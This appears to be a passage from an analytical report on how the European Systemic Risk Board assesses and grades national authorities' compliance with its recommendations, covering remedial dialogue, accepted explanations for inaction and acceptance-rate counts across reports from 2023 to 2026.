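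In the January 2026 assessment, every addressee that the team approached in this way sent more information and got a higher grade. The ESRB reported that this happened in "several cases", but did not publish the provisional grades or what the addressees had sent. None of the 33 addressees had a final grade below LC on any sub-recommendation.

The grades may have risen because the addressees supplied missing facts, and the missing and incomplete forms are good evidence for this. Under the standards, an authority that had not returned its form was graded insufficiently explained (IE), but it was regraded sufficiently explained (SE) once it returned the form and showed that nobody had asked it for information about a branch. Such a jump from 0 to 1 is little evidence of how generous the assessors were, since the first grade reflected missing paperwork.

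The other explanation is that the dialogue pushes grades only upward. The ESRB invites addressees with low grades to add information, and they send whatever helps their case, but nobody asks addressees with high grades for evidence against themselves. Suppose the assessors grade two authorities too harshly and two too kindly. The dialogue will probably correct the harsh grades and leave the kind ones alone, so the average rises even if every assessor is fair.

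The standards also made some upgrades very easy. Some authorities had important foreign branches in their country but had never asked another authority for information about them. Such an authority was graded SE if it stated that it already had all the information it needed, and non-compliant (NC) if it did not. That one statement could move it from the lowest grade to the highest, and the standard did not require any evidence for it.

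An example from August 2024 shows how the two explanations can overlap. The Swedish financial supervisor had not notified the ESRB that it would continue to apply a French measure after France adjusted it. When the assessors asked, the supervisor explained its decision, and they graded it "sufficiently explained" (SE) for that measure and "fully compliant" (FC) for the whole recommendation on notifications. The explanation supplied a missing fact, but it also let the supervisor get full marks without having sent the notification that the recommendation asked for.

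Most of the upgrades in January 2026 probably came from addressees supplying missing facts, given the state of the forms. But a dialogue in which every addressee succeeds is weak evidence that the final grades are right. If the ESRB published each provisional grade next to the final one, with a line explaining any change, readers could judge for themselves.

Talking to the assessors does not always lead to a better grade. The August 2025 team shared its preliminary findings with the three European Supervisory Authorities and still gave them LC. The June 2026 team also gave them LC, after a dialogue in December 2025. The ESRB called these exchanges informal and used them partly to give the authorities early feedback on the framework, so they differ somewhat from a remedial dialogue.

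### How far assessors can check what they read

The remedial dialogue assumes that addressees describe their own actions accurately, and the assessors have only a few ways to test this.

One way is to compare two accounts of the same event, as the January 2026 team did with exchanges of information about bank branches. The ESRB warned that authorities' misunderstandings about which exchanges counted could undermine "the credibility and reliability of the reporting process". However, authorities were not marked down for the mistake. An authority whose reported exchange did not count could still get SE because it had not received a valid request. The team also could not check every exchange, because some involved UK authorities, which were not addressees and which it had no mandate to contact.

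Assessors can also look at documents that the addressee did not mention. In the same assessment, some authorities forgot to report that they had signed memoranda of understanding on sharing information. The team found three groups of countries with such agreements and gave credit to all their members. The 26 countries it listed, plus the ECB, are exactly the 27 addressees that it graded FC on this request. The team had no concrete evidence that anyone had used the agreements to share the kind of information that the recommendation was about, but under its standards, confirming that the agreements existed was enough for the top grade.

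The August 2024 team used the ESRB's own list of national measures in a similar way. Poland and Slovenia had each reported a date for one notification that differed from the date on the list. The assessors accepted the list, according to which both countries had notified on time. Self-reports can therefore contain errors that hurt the authority that wrote them, which suggests that some errors come from carelessness rather than an attempt to look good.

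It is much harder to find something that an authority has not reported anywhere. The reciprocity recommendation asks authorities to notify the ESRB of every macroprudential measure they adopt, but the August 2024 team looked only at measures that authorities had mentioned in their reports or had already notified. If an authority had adopted a measure and never told the ESRB, it would have broken the request completely and the team would not have noticed. The team knew this, but to find such measures it would have had to agree on a full list of relevant measures, identify every authority that could adopt one, and read everything those authorities had published. It decided that this would take so long that its report would be out of date when it appeared.

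The team for the first reciprocity report assessed each country separately and took three years to write it. The second and third teams organised their reports by recommendation and put the results in tables, and the third gave reasons in the main text only for grades below fully compliant (FC). These changes made the reports much quicker to produce, but readers now have to look in a separate annex to find out why an authority was graded FC.

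Late responses also delay assessments. When the January 2026 team started work, neither the European Commission nor the European Banking Authority had returned its form. The Commission's had been due at the end of 2022 and the Authority's at the end of 2023. The ESRB moved both deadlines to 20 June 2025. Under the Handbook, only the General Board can extend a deadline. Both addressees were still graded fully compliant overall, although the team was supposed to grade reporting too.

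The four assessments in the table took about a year from the deadline to publication. That schedule is tolerable for capital rules, which change slowly. It was less useful for the cyber framework, which the ESRB wanted in operation by January 2025 and graded in a report published that August. An AI developer might replace a model before a report on it came out on this schedule.

### From the draft to the published grade

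The General Board makes the final decision on the assessment team's report, at a meeting or in writing. The team first sends a draft to the Advisory Technical Committee for comments. If the comments are minor, the report goes straight to the General Board. If they are substantial, the team may have to contact the addressees again, and must either change the report or explain to the committee why it has not. The committee then approves the report and passes it to the General Board.

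Many of the authorities under assessment have seats on the committee, the General Board or both. An authority unhappy with its grade can therefore contest it through its own representative as well as through the remedial dialogue. Assessors must stay out of discussions of their own authority's grade, but the Handbook has no such rule for these representatives. This access gives national authorities a second chance to correct mistakes, but also an opportunity to lobby.

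An addressee that still disagrees after the General Board's decision may ask the ESRB to add an annex recording its disagreement. The Handbook provides no appeal to an independent body. None of the four reports published between August 2024 and June 2026 includes such an annex, which is unsurprising because nearly all addressees received good grades.

The Secretariat sends the responses and the reports to the Council. Under the Handbook, the General Board sends the notice described in Article 17 when an addressee has failed to justify its inaction, and also when it has only partially implemented a recommendation. The results may also go to the EU's finance ministers and to the Economic and Financial Committee, a group of senior officials who advise them. An authority whose grade rises from PC to LC during the dialogue may therefore avoid a formal notice to the Council as well as an embarrassing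 grade.

The General Board can return to a recommendation later if it sees a need or if new risks emerge. It may repeat the whole assessment, survey how well the recommendation is working, or ask addressees what they have done since. None of this is required, so a grade may stand indefinitely. Some recommendations set their own reporting schedule. For example, authorities must report on reciprocity every two years, although the ESRB cancelled the 2019 round because of the pandemic and the second reports were not due until 2021.

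### Do peers go easy on each other?

The results look generous. All 66 overall grades the ESRB gave in these four reports were positive, counting each joint grade for the three European Supervisory Authorities as one. The safeguards do not rule out leniency as the cause. The conflict rule prevents a Polish assessor from grading Poland, but not from going easy on Portugal while a Portuguese colleague grades Poland. In January 2026 the five assessors' home countries were all waiting for grades from the other members of the team. A second assessor can catch an individual's mistake or favouritism, and a consistency review can catch a team that favours some countries over others, but neither will detect a team that is equally lenient with every country.

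But the assessors do give colleagues bad grades on particular points. In August 2024 Poland got PC for notifying the ESRB of its measures late and France for reciprocating measures late, although both countries' central banks had an assessor on the team. Denmark and Slovenia also got PC for their notifications, and Norway got the lower MN (materially non-compliant) for the timing of its reciprocation. The team also rejected Finland's reasons for applying a Norwegian capital buffer at 3.5% instead of 4.5%.

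Almost all of these low grades concern a date or a number. The assessors were much more lenient about requests requiring judgement. For example, authorities had to assess whether their measures would affect other countries, such as by pushing lending across a border, but the recommendation did not specify how thorough this assessment had to be. The assessors accepted most of the statements they received, and did not lower the grade of an authority that sent none if they thought significant effects were unlikely. All 30 countries were graded fully compliant with that part of the recommendation.

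The objection is partly right, but friendship between colleagues is probably not the main cause of lenient grades. When the drafters set a two-week deadline, an assessor could count the days and give a low grade without accusing anyone of bad work. When they asked an authority for an assessment without saying what a good one contains, a low grade would have set the assessor's opinion against a fellow expert's, and the assessors mostly gave the authority the benefit of the doubt. Outside graders would have faced the same vague request. The assessors themselves asked the ESRB to set minimum requirements for these assessments.

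## When the ESRB accepts an explanation for not acting

An addressee that does not act on a recommendation can score as high as one that fully implements it, if the assessment team accepts its explanation. The ESRB has given its teams only a short test for judging these explanations, and it has published very few examples of explanations that failed.

### The test

In its Handbook, the ESRB asks for "a complete and well-reasoned explanation for the lack of implementation". An addressee that gives one gets the grade "sufficiently explained" (SE), and an addressee whose reasons do not justify its inaction gets "insufficiently explained" (IE). In the Handbook's one example of a good reason, a request targets a systemic risk that does not affect the addressee, and the assessors may accept that as sufficient for that request. The ESRB did not specify what evidence the addressee must supply, or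 whether the cost of acting could ever be a sufficient reason.

The team that graded the recommendation on bank branches used different wording. In the ESRB's January 2026 report, an addressee gets SE if it gives a "detailed and adequate justification" for any inaction, departure from the recommendation or delay. The team probably took this wording from the ESRB's recommendations. The 2015 recommendation on reciprocity, for example, uses almost the same words to list the same three things that authorities should justify when they report.

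The difference matters when an authority did less than the ESRB asked, or did it late. Under the Handbook's wording, its response would be graded on the scale for action, probably as largely or partially compliant (LC or PC). Under the wording of the January 2026 assessment, the assessors could give it SE, which earns full marks. This made no visible difference in that assessment, because every SE in the published tables went to an addressee that had not taken the step at all. The assessors also kept the narrower meaning in their key to the coloured tables, where SE means that the addressee took no action.

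Some implementation standards fill the gaps in the test by listing acceptable reasons. In the ESRB's August 2024 assessment of the reciprocity recommendation, nine of the ten requests had a standard for SE. Five of these named at least one acceptable reason. The other four, which were about notifying the ESRB or asking other countries to reciprocate, only required "sufficient explanations". The January 2026 team likewise required only "adequate justification" for SE on the European Commission's review of EU law and on both requests to the European Banking Authority. Such general wording doesn't help an assessor decide whether a justification is adequate.

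Unlike a closed list, an open standard lets assessors accept sound explanations that its drafters didn't foresee. But teams then have to decide similar cases from scratch, and they don't always decide them the same way. For example, the ECB did not use its power to raise banks' capital buffers in the periods covered by the reciprocity reports of December 2021 and August 2024. The ESRB left the ECB out of the earlier assessment for this reason, but included it in the later one and graded it SE. Either choice is defensible, but only the later one added an accepted explanation to the results.

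### Six kinds of reason

Most explanations that the assessors accepted in these three reports fall into a few categories. The table also includes a reason that the standards allow, though none of the three reports describes a case of it.

| Reason | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is absent or very small | Sixteen countries did not copy other countries' capital rules because their banks had little business there | August 2024 |
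| No occasion to act arose | Authorities did not send information on a bank because nobody had asked for it | January 2026 |
| The addressee meets the aim by other means | Slovakia could already exchange information without a special agreement | January 2026 |
| The law does not allow the step | An authority without a mandate to share information would get SE, but no case appears | January 2026 |
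| The delay was justified | Ireland got SE on a request about deadlines | August 2024 |
| The measure would be redundant | The European Banking Authority did not write guidelines that would have overlapped with existing rules | January 2026 |

Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. An assessor can compare a bank's foreign lending with a threshold, but has to rely much more on the addressee's word when the addressee claims to have all the information it needs already.

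### Risks that are too small to matter

The clearest cases of the ESRB accepting an explanation for not acting involve reciprocity, under which countries apply each other's capital requirements to their own banks. Without reciprocity, foreign banks could undercut domestic ones and the risk would keep growing.

The December 2021 report covered two such measures. Belgium had raised the risk weights on Belgian mortgages by five percentage points for banks that calculate the weights with their own models. Estonia had imposed a systemic risk buffer, an extra layer of capital, equal to 1% of banks' domestic exposures. Of the 28 Member States at the time, 13 told the ESRB that they had decided to reciprocate one or both. The assessors accepted the reasons given by all but one of the authorities that declined.

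Authorities that did not reciprocate the Belgian measure explained that none of their banks with such models had a branch in Belgium or did a material amount of mortgage lending there from abroad. A few authorities explained that they did not reciprocate the Estonian buffer because they had already imposed a systemic risk buffer on their own banks. That buffer presumably covered those banks' loans in Estonia too. In the table above, these authorities belong with those that met the aim by other means.

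By August 2024 the assessment covered nine measures from seven countries, including a Belgian buffer on mortgages and a French limit on lending to highly indebted companies. Sixteen countries reciprocated none of the measures and got SE because their banks' exposures were immaterial. The ECB also got SE, bringing the total to 17 of the 31 addressees.

Immateriality is a good reason for not acting because it can be tested against a threshold that the authority did not choose. The ESRB recommends a threshold for each measure, based on a proposal by the country that introduced the measure. An authority may exempt a bank whose exposure is below the threshold. It may also set a lower threshold, but it loses marks for setting a higher one. An authority whose banks are all below the recommended threshold therefore has a simple and fairly objective reason for doing nothing.

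The assessors did not make full use of this advantage. In 2021 they checked that addressees had supplied supporting evidence but did not evaluate its content. The 2024 standard allowed SE when exposures were immaterial in all of a country's institutions but did not require the authority to report the figures.

The standards are also stricter on authorities that act than on those that don't. An authority that reciprocates a measure but exempts its small lenders must monitor whether lending shifts to them, or it gets PC, worth half marks. An authority that declines to reciprocate because all its banks are small lenders gets full marks. The standard for SE doesn't mention monitoring, even though lending could shift in that country too. The threshold also applies to each bank separately, so many banks could stay below it and together lend a significant amount.

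### Bank branches and the requests that nobody made

The January 2026 assessment concerned requests that applied only when someone asked for information. A bank can expand abroad by setting up a subsidiary, which is a separate company, or by opening a branch, which is part of the bank itself. Banks were increasingly choosing branches, and in September 2019 the ESRB recommended four things to make sure that authorities in the host country had the data to judge the risks:

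- **Exchange, A(1):** authorities in a bank's home country should supply information when a host authority sends a reasoned request.
- **Agreements, A(2):** authorities should sign agreements that make such exchanges easier, where they consider them necessary.
- **Law, B:** the European Commission should look for obstacles in EU law and propose to remove them.
- **Guidelines and monitoring, C:** the European Banking Authority should write guidelines for the exchanges and monitor how well they work.

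The team graded 30 countries and the ECB on A(1), both as home authorities that might receive a request for information and as host authorities that might send one. Only four had done either between 2021 and 2024. Austria and France had supplied information, and Belgium and Slovenia had requested it, in two exchanges. One happened once and concerned reciprocating a capital measure. The other happened every year, concerned one branch, and had already appeared in the 2021 interim assessment, so the team found only one new exchange of the kind the ESRB had recommended.

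The other 27 addressees had neither sent nor received a request, and all of them were graded SE. As home authorities, they were fully excused because nobody had asked them for anything. As hosts, they had to either give evidence that no foreign branch in their country was relevant for financial stability or declare that they already had all the information they needed. Under the recommendation, relevant branches included any with a market share above 2% in certain kinds of lending.

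Whether the home authorities' excuse holds depends on whether the hosts had good reasons not to ask. Only about half of the 31 addressees reported a relevant branch, which explains many of the missing requests. But only Belgium and Slovenia sent a request, so at least a dozen hosts with relevant branches must have relied on the declaration that they had enough information.

That declaration was probably true in most cases. Supervisors of cross-border banks already meet in groups called supervisory colleges, and almost all addressees told the ESRB that they got enough information through existing supervisory channels. In some countries, the same institution supervises individual banks and watches over the financial system, so its departments can easily share data. The team left out exchanges that served the supervision of single banks, but these also suggest that information was crossing borders.

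The ESRB went further and concluded that the assessment had confirmed that the existing framework gave authorities sufficient data. This conclusion was based mostly on the authorities' own statements, which an authority unaware of gaps in its data could have made in good faith. The team could have tested the claim by asking a few host authorities with large foreign branches to show what data they held on the parent bank's capital, funding and recovery plans, which the recommendation treats as important.

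Bulgaria, Liechtenstein, Slovenia and Slovakia got SE on the request for agreements because they declared that they could exchange information freely without them. This is a stronger explanation than "we have all we need", because assessors can check an authority's legal powers without knowing what data it holds. Bulgaria, Liechtenstein and Slovakia got SE on both requests and were the only addressees with an overall SE.

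### The guidelines that the European Banking Authority did not write

The European Banking Authority issued none of the guidelines that the ESRB had asked for. It gave the team three reasons:

1. Authorities had made few exchanges of the kind covered by the recommendation.
2. Nobody had identified or reported any specific obstacle to such exchanges.
3. Authorities were already exchanging information on branches smoothly under existing law.

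It could also point to recent changes in EU banking law that had made exchanges easier. The assessors shared this reasoning and agreed that not issuing the guidelines could be seen as "in the spirit of simplification", because regulators should avoid overlapping or redundant rules. They also cited proportionality and concluded that guidelines were not currently needed.

In 2021 the ESRB attributed the small number of exchanges partly to the lack of guidelines. By 2026 the European Banking Authority was citing the small number of exchanges as its reason for not having written them. The weakness in this argument is that both sides can justify inaction indefinitely if authorities wait for guidelines before they exchange information and the agency waits for exchanges before it writes guidelines.

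The assessors had an answer to this, although they did not spell it out. By the second assessment, most authorities said they did not need more information, so missing guidelines no longer explained why they made so few requests. This answer depends on those statements being accurate. The agency's second reason also depends on how hard anyone looked for obstacles, and its monitoring, the other half of the request, was graded LC. Under the standards, LC meant that the agency had monitored exchanges on an ad hoc basis and submitted one report, whereas full compliance required regular monitoring and at least one report a year. The assessors did have their own evidence for the first reason, because they had just graded 31 authorities and found two exchanges.

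With weights of 70% for the guidelines and 30% for the monitoring, the European Banking Authority scored:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925

This made the agency fully compliant (FC) overall. If the team had rejected its explanation, it would have scored 0.225, which is materially non-compliant (MN). If the team had decided that the request for guidelines no longer applied and left it out, as the August 2024 team did with some requests, only the monitoring would have counted, and the score would have been 0.75, or largely compliant. The accepted explanation therefore raised the agency's overall grade above its grade for the monitoring, the only part of the recommendation that it had carried out.

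The team accepted the explanation on the condition that the European Banking Authority keep monitoring the exchanges and, if problems appear, look for the cause and reconsider whether guidelines would help. The condition is sensible because the agency's reason for not acting may stop being true. But the ESRB called the team's review its "second and final assessment" of the recommendation, so no team will grade whether the agency met the condition unless the General Board reopens the matter.

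### Legal obstacles and delays

The Handbook lets assessors take an addressee's legal powers into account. In January 2026, the standard for exchanging information allowed a grade of SE for a home authority that had received a request but lacked a mandate to answer it. No authority needed this explanation, because every home authority that received a request answered it.

The reciprocity recommendation is stricter about legal gaps. If a country's law does not provide for a measure that another country has introduced, the authority should consult the ESRB and adopt the available measure with the most similar effect. The assessors then check whether the substitute has the same economic impact, scope and penalties. An authority that lacks the legal power to use a particular instrument is therefore still expected to deal with the risk. This seems the better rule whenever a substitute exists,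 since authorities could otherwise excuse inaction by citing gaps in laws they may have helped to write.

Justified delays are harder to find in the published reports. In August 2024 Ireland got SE on C(3), the request to reciprocate within a set period and, where possible, to apply the measure from the same date as the original country. The main text of the report does not explain this grade, and the standards for C(3) listed SE as not applicable and graded lateness by the number of days. Either the assessors found a reason that the standards had not foreseen or the table contains a mistake.

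### Explanations that the assessors rejected

The ESRB has published very few rejections. In the August 2024 and January 2026 reports, no addressee received a final grade of IE on any request. In the December 2021 report, the assessors judged one refusal to reciprocate insufficiently explained, but their conclusions don't name the authority or describe its argument. The 2013 report on foreign-currency lending names two authorities, Belgium's and Denmark's.

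The most informative rejection, which was not graded IE, concerns the Finnish financial supervisor's decision to apply Norway's 4.5% systemic risk buffer at only 3.5%. The supervisor argued that the Norwegian buffer might partly overlap with the extra capital that large, systemically important banks already hold, and that it was uncertain whether the full rate was proportionate for Finnish banks.

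The assessors were not persuaded. They pointed out that countries should introduce the same measure or the closest equivalent. Foreign banks with a lower requirement would have an advantage over their competitors in Norway, and if they used it to gain market share, Norway would find it harder to reduce the risk. The assessors did not say in the main text of the report whether they thought the two buffers overlapped, so Finland could reasonably feel that they had described the harm without answering its argument.

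The same team accepted six other refusals from Finland. The supervisor had not reciprocated the French, Luxembourg, Dutch, Lithuanian, German and Belgian measures because Finnish banks had too little business in those areas, so these refusals probably did little harm to the countries that had asked for help. The lower rate in Norway, however, benefited Finnish banks at Norway's expense. The supervisor justified it by saying that it could not rule out an overlap, but did not claim to have measured one. The assessors seem to have put the burden of proof on the authority that wanted to do less, although the Handbook has no rule on this.

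Finland had acted in part, so the assessors gave it PC for the Norwegian buffer instead of IE. If it had refused to reciprocate the buffer at all and given the same reasons, it would presumably have got IE and no marks. Counting IE grades therefore misses some rejected explanations, including this one.

The six accepted refusals also reduced the effect of the rejected explanation by raising Finland's average on the request to reciprocate from 0.75 (largely compliant, or LC) to 0.94 (fully compliant). Finland's own table still shows LC, possibly because it counts only the measures on which Finland acted.

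Finland was also late. The ESRB had asked countries to reciprocate the buffer by 11 December 2022, and the Finnish supervisor did so on 28 June 2023. In between, the ESRB issued a new recommendation that renewed the Norwegian measure with a lower threshold. The assessors decided this did not extend the original deadline and graded Finland MN for the delay.

Published rejections may be rare because the explanations were good, but the ESRB publishes only final grades, so bad explanations resolved in the remedial dialogue don't appear. Some standards also left little room for rejection. The table for the European Banking Authority's guidelines used IE only for a missing form and had no row for an agency that returned the form with a poor reason.

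This secrecy harms addressees as well as the public. Addressees can learn from the reports which reasons the ESRB has accepted, but they have almost no examples of where it draws the line. The reports are therefore more useful to an authority that wants to avoid acting than to one that wants to know whether it should act.

### Should an accepted refusal score as high as full compliance?

The first reason for equal marks is that the ESRB can be wrong. It writes recommendations for up to 31 addressees at once, and by the time it grades the responses, years later, the law and the markets may have changed. National authorities also know their own banks better than the drafters did. If they lost marks for using that knowledge, they would have a reason to follow advice they had good grounds to reject.

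Equal marks also fit the principle of proportionality, since doing nothing is the proportionate response to a risk that a country's banks barely face. If SE scored lower, the 16 countries that reciprocated nothing in 2024 could have improved their grades by adopting rules that affected nobody. This would have given their banks more rules to read without making the financial system safer. A lower score might also encourage authorities to present inaction as a small or symbolic action, which assessors would find harder to judge than an open refusal.

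One objection is that assessors can give an explanation only full marks or none, although they grade action on a scale of five. An assessor who doubts a colleague's reasons must either ignore those doubts or give the colleague's institution a zero. Most people would hesitate to give a zero, so doubtful explanations are likely to get full marks. Even a completely impartial assessor would have no grade that expresses moderate doubt.

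Readers also can't tell from equal grades how much each addressee did. In its January 2026 report, the ESRB stated that all 31 addressees complied with the recommendation on exchanging information and that 28 were fully compliant. Both statements follow from the grading method, but a reader who saw only the overall grades would probably imagine regular exchanges across Europe, when the assessment team had found two. The ESRB published and explained the separate grades, so it did not conceal anything, but "fully compliant" is a misleading label for an authority that never made or received a request.

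The grades also don't show whether the recommendation was needed. If the ESRB accepts explanations for not acting from 27 of 31 addressees, it may have asked for something most of them did not need, or it may have asked for something useful and then accepted weak reasons for not doing it. The SE grades would be the same either way. The recommendation could also have been a precaution, in which case a lack of requests would not be a sign of failure. To tell these cases apart, the ESRB would need evidence from outside the forms, such as a case in which trouble at a foreign branch surprised a host authority.

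These objections concern what the ESRB reports about its recommendations more than how it treats addressees. An authority with a good reason not to act has done what the law requires, and giving it less than full marks would be unfair. But the ESRB also uses these marks to describe the success of the recommendation, and counting how many addressees changed what they were doing would be more informative for that purpose. In the branches case, the changes the assessors could point to were one new exchange, some agreements not specifically about macroprudential policy, and the Commission's changes to EU law.

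## How often explanations have been accepted

In four compliance reports published between February 2023 and January 2026, the ESRB gave addressees dozens of grades of "sufficiently explained" (SE) and none of "insufficiently explained" (IE), an acceptance rate of 100%. That figure is easy to misread, because many of these addressees had not refused anything and another team could have graded the same behaviour differently.

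### Six reports

The tally below comes from the result tables and charts of six reports. Two of the recommendations are new here.

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up while credit is growing fast. Authorities release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. In 2014 the ESRB issued 20 sub-recommendations on how authorities should set the buffer rate. It published its second assessment of the responses in July 2024.

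The other recommendation, from May 2020, concerns margin calls, demands for more collateral when prices move against a trader. Sub-recommendation D(1) asked national authorities to contribute to international discussions on keeping these demands from making a crisis worse. Sub-recommendation B(1) asked the European Securities and Markets Authority to revise the rules on liquidity stress tests at central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. The ESRB reported on both in February 2023.

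| Report | Addressees | SE on single requests | IE on single requests | SE overall | Lowest grade on a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB, February 2023, margin calls | 28 | D(1): 20 | 0 | 20 | LC |
| ESRB, July 2024, countercyclical buffer | 31 | A(6): 31; A(4): 19; D(4): 14; D(2): 8; D(3): 7; five others: 8 | 0 | 0 | NC |
| ESRB, August 2024, reciprocity | 31 | C(1): 17; C(3): 1 | 0 | 1 | MN |
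| ESRB, August 2025, cyber framework | 3, graded jointly | 0 | 0 | 0 | LC |
| ESRB, January 2026, bank branches | 33 | A(1): 27; A(2): 4; C(1): 1 | 0 | 3 | LC |
| ESRB, June 2026, obstacles to the cyber framework | 3, graded jointly | 0 | 0 | 0 | LC |

No addressee in the table got IE overall either.

The February 2023 row is partly a reconstruction. The ESRB charted the D(1) results as shares, with 74% SE, 19% fully compliant (FC) and 7% largely compliant (LC). The smallest group that produces these rounded shares has 27 members, which is also the number of EU Member States. In a group of that size, the shares would correspond to 20, five and two members. The two reports on the cyber framework give the three European Supervisory Authorities a single joint grade, so readers cannot tell whether one did more than the others.

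The ESRB's summaries are sometimes more favourable than its results. In February 2023 it wrote that most jurisdictions had "actively participated" in the international discussions, although about three quarters of the addressees got SE, the grade for taking no action. Many of them may have had no seat in the bodies that held the discussions, since the ESRB expected participation only "where applicable". In July 2024 it wrote that a majority of national authorities fully complied with D(4), which asked them to publish indicators of financial stress every quarter. But in the results table, 14 of the 30 got FC and another 14 got SE.

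The three rejections from older reports, two in 2013 and one in 2021, fall outside the table.

### Five counts from one table

The share of accepted explanations depends heavily on the unit counted. The ESRB's January 2026 table for the recommendation on bank branches yields five different shares for the same 31 addressees.

| What one counts | SE | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for each role under A(1), exchanging information | 58 | 62 | 94% |
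| Addressees with SE on at least one request | 28 | 31 | 90% |
| Addressees with SE on A(1) | 27 | 31 | 87% |
| Addressees with SE on A(2), signing agreements | 4 | 31 | 13% |
| Addressees with SE overall | 3 | 31 | 10% |

Each of the 31 addressees got two grades on A(1), one as a home authority and one as a host. Only four of these 62 grades were FC, and the other 58 were SE. The four FC grades went to authorities that had exchanged information. Each of them had SE in its other role, but because both grades are worth 1, the average was FC. Combining each addressee's two grades into one therefore reduces the number of SE grades from 58 to 27.

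The number falls again at the last step, because only three addressees had SE on both requests. The remaining 25 addressees with an accepted explanation had acted on one of the two requests, so they got FC overall.

The 10% and the 94% are both correct, though a supporter of act or explain could quote the first and a critic the second. The most useful unit to count is the one at which assessors accept or reject a reason, but that unit varies between reports. For reciprocity, the team judged each foreign measure separately. The ESRB's August 2024 table, which gives grades by request, therefore shows no SE for Finland, although the team had accepted its reasons for not reciprocating six measures.

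### The acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the number of SE grades divided by the total number of SE and IE grades. Counted by request, it was 20 out of 20 in the February 2023 report, 87 out of 87 in July 2024, 18 out of 18 in August 2024 and 32 out of 32 in January 2026. The two reports on the cyber framework contain no cases of inaction, so they don't affect the rate. Pooling the four would mix cases that have little in common.

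Of the 87 explanations accepted in the ESRB report of July 2024, 50 concerned two requests that the addressees apparently had no occasion to act on. All 31 addressees of the recommendation on the countercyclical buffer got SE on A(6), which asked them to recognise other countries' buffer rates beyond what the law requires. EU law already makes countries recognise rates below 2.5%, and presumably there was no higher rate to recognise. Nineteen of the 31 also got SE on A(4), on how to release the buffer, apparently because they had not had to lower their rate.

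The number of accepted explanations also depends on whether a team uses the grade "not applicable" (NA). In the August 2024 assessment, 17 addressees had reciprocated nothing. The team gave them SE on C(1), the request to reciprocate, and NA on the three requests about which measure to use, when to adopt it and how to notify the ESRB. If the team had graded those three requests SE as well, the report would contain 69 accepted explanations instead of 18, even though the addressees had done nothing differently.

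Some failures to act receive other grades. In July 2024, Liechtenstein was graded non-compliant (NC) on two requests to publish information about the buffer, and Sweden was graded NC on one. If these three cases count as inaction without a good reason, the acceptance rate in that report falls from 100% to 97%.

A positive grade can also hide a disagreement about whether an authority had the power to act. The European Securities and Markets Authority told the ESRB that EU law did not allow it to change the rules on stress tests in the way B(1) suggested. The assessors discussed this at length with the ESRB Secretariat's lawyers and concluded that the law did allow it. The ESRB still graded the authority largely compliant (LC), and suggested that legislators could settle the legal question in a coming review of the law.

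The published grades are final and include any upgrades from the remedial dialogue. The four reports therefore support only the claim that an addressee that goes through the whole process and gives a reason is very unlikely to end up with IE. They do not show how often the ESRB accepts a bad reason, because no independent reader has judged which reasons were good.

A more informative rate would count only the cases in which an addressee could have acted but decided not to. For August 2024, these include the 16 countries whose banks had too little business abroad to justify reciprocity. For January 2026, they include the European Banking Authority, which did not write its guidelines, and the host authorities that had important foreign branches but asked for no information. Such cases are harder to identify for the countercyclical buffer, because the findings chapter of the July 2024 report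 gives the grades without each authority's reasons.

### Assessments outside the scale

In May 2020 the ESRB recommended that national authorities monitor how debt moratoria, which let borrowers postpone loan payments during the pandemic, affected financial stability. To get a quick result, it assessed their responses without using the Handbook, so a count of SE and IE grades should exclude these responses.

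Speed was a good reason not to use the full method, which usually takes about a year. Many of the moratoria would probably have ended by then. Without it, though, nobody can compare the responses with those to other recommendations, or work out how often the ESRB would have accepted an explanation.

The team that assessed responses to the recommendation on margin calls simplified the method less. Each addressee had only one request to answer, so the team skipped the weights and averages but kept the seven grades and the review by two assessors. This made the results comparable with those in other reports, but the report still came out about 14 months after responses were due at the end of December 2021.

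The tally also excludes recommendations that the General Board decided not to publish, and it is unclear which way this biases the acceptance rate. The ESRB might keep a recommendation confidential because it concerns a weakness in one country, and an authority in that position may have more reason to resist. But an authority may also find it easier to follow advice that its banks and parliament don't know about. The ESRB could publish the number of confidential recommendations and the totals for each grade without naming anyone. This would also show whether publication improves compliance, which is the assumption behind publishing grades.

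### What high grades show

Accepted explanations are not the main reason for the high averages. In the July 2024 assessment of the countercyclical buffer, the team gave 574 grades to 31 addressees, leaving out requests that did not apply. The simple average of these grades, without the ESRB's weights, is 0.98. It is still 0.98 without the 87 SE grades, which mark accepted explanations, because the addressees that acted also got nearly full marks.

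The high grades have four plausible causes. Addressees may have done what the ESRB wanted, or the requests may have been easy to meet. Addressees also help to adopt the recommendations, so they may adopt only what they already intend to do. Finally, the remedial dialogue may have raised the grades. The evidence is best for easy requests, though the other causes probably contribute.

Some requests in the buffer recommendation are almost impossible to fail. C(1) asked authorities to take a range of information into account when they judge whether risk is building up, and all 31 addressees got FC. C(3) asked them to publish certain indicators on their websites every quarter, which anyone can check. Only 20 got FC on C(3), while seven got LC, one partially compliant (PC), two NC and one SE. Similarly, for the requests on releasing the buffer, all 30 national authorities got FC for taking a range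 of information into account, but only 14 did for publishing indicators. The same assessors graded the same authorities in each case, so the difference must come from the requests.

Some of the requests also overlapped with EU law, which already required authorities to publish a reference value for the buffer every quarter, based on how far credit, relative to the size of the economy, had risen above its long-term trend. An authority that obeyed the law had already done much of what recommendation B asked, since that recommendation covers how to calculate this value. But authorities might have weighed the evidence carefully and neglected to publish it, which would produce the same pattern of grades. The assessors could check by reading the internal records of a sample of buffer decisions to see whether the indicators had influenced them.

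The best evidence of real compliance comes from A(4), on releasing the buffer. In the first assessment, in 2017, every authority assessed on it except the United Kingdom's was graded "sufficiently explained" (SE), because none of them had needed to lower its rate. Many authorities then released their buffers during the pandemic. The second assessment team, using the same standards and weights, graded ten of them fully compliant (FC). It graded Slovakia partially compliant (PC) because Slovakia had not properly reported how long it expected to keep the rate from rising again. These authorities had truthfully explained that they had no occasion to act, and when one came, nearly all of them acted as the ESRB had asked.

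This is a fairly weak test, because releasing a buffer eases the demands on banks, and banks rarely object to that. Raising the rate in good times is harder. An authority that had never raised its rate above zero had nothing to release in 2020, so it could get SE on A(4) because of its own earlier caution about raising the rate. The ESRB reported that seven authorities had since decided to keep a rate of 1% to 2% even when risks are normal, and thought the pandemic was the likely reason. A stronger test of real compliance would compare what authorities did before and after a recommendation, or compare them with similar authorities outside its scope.

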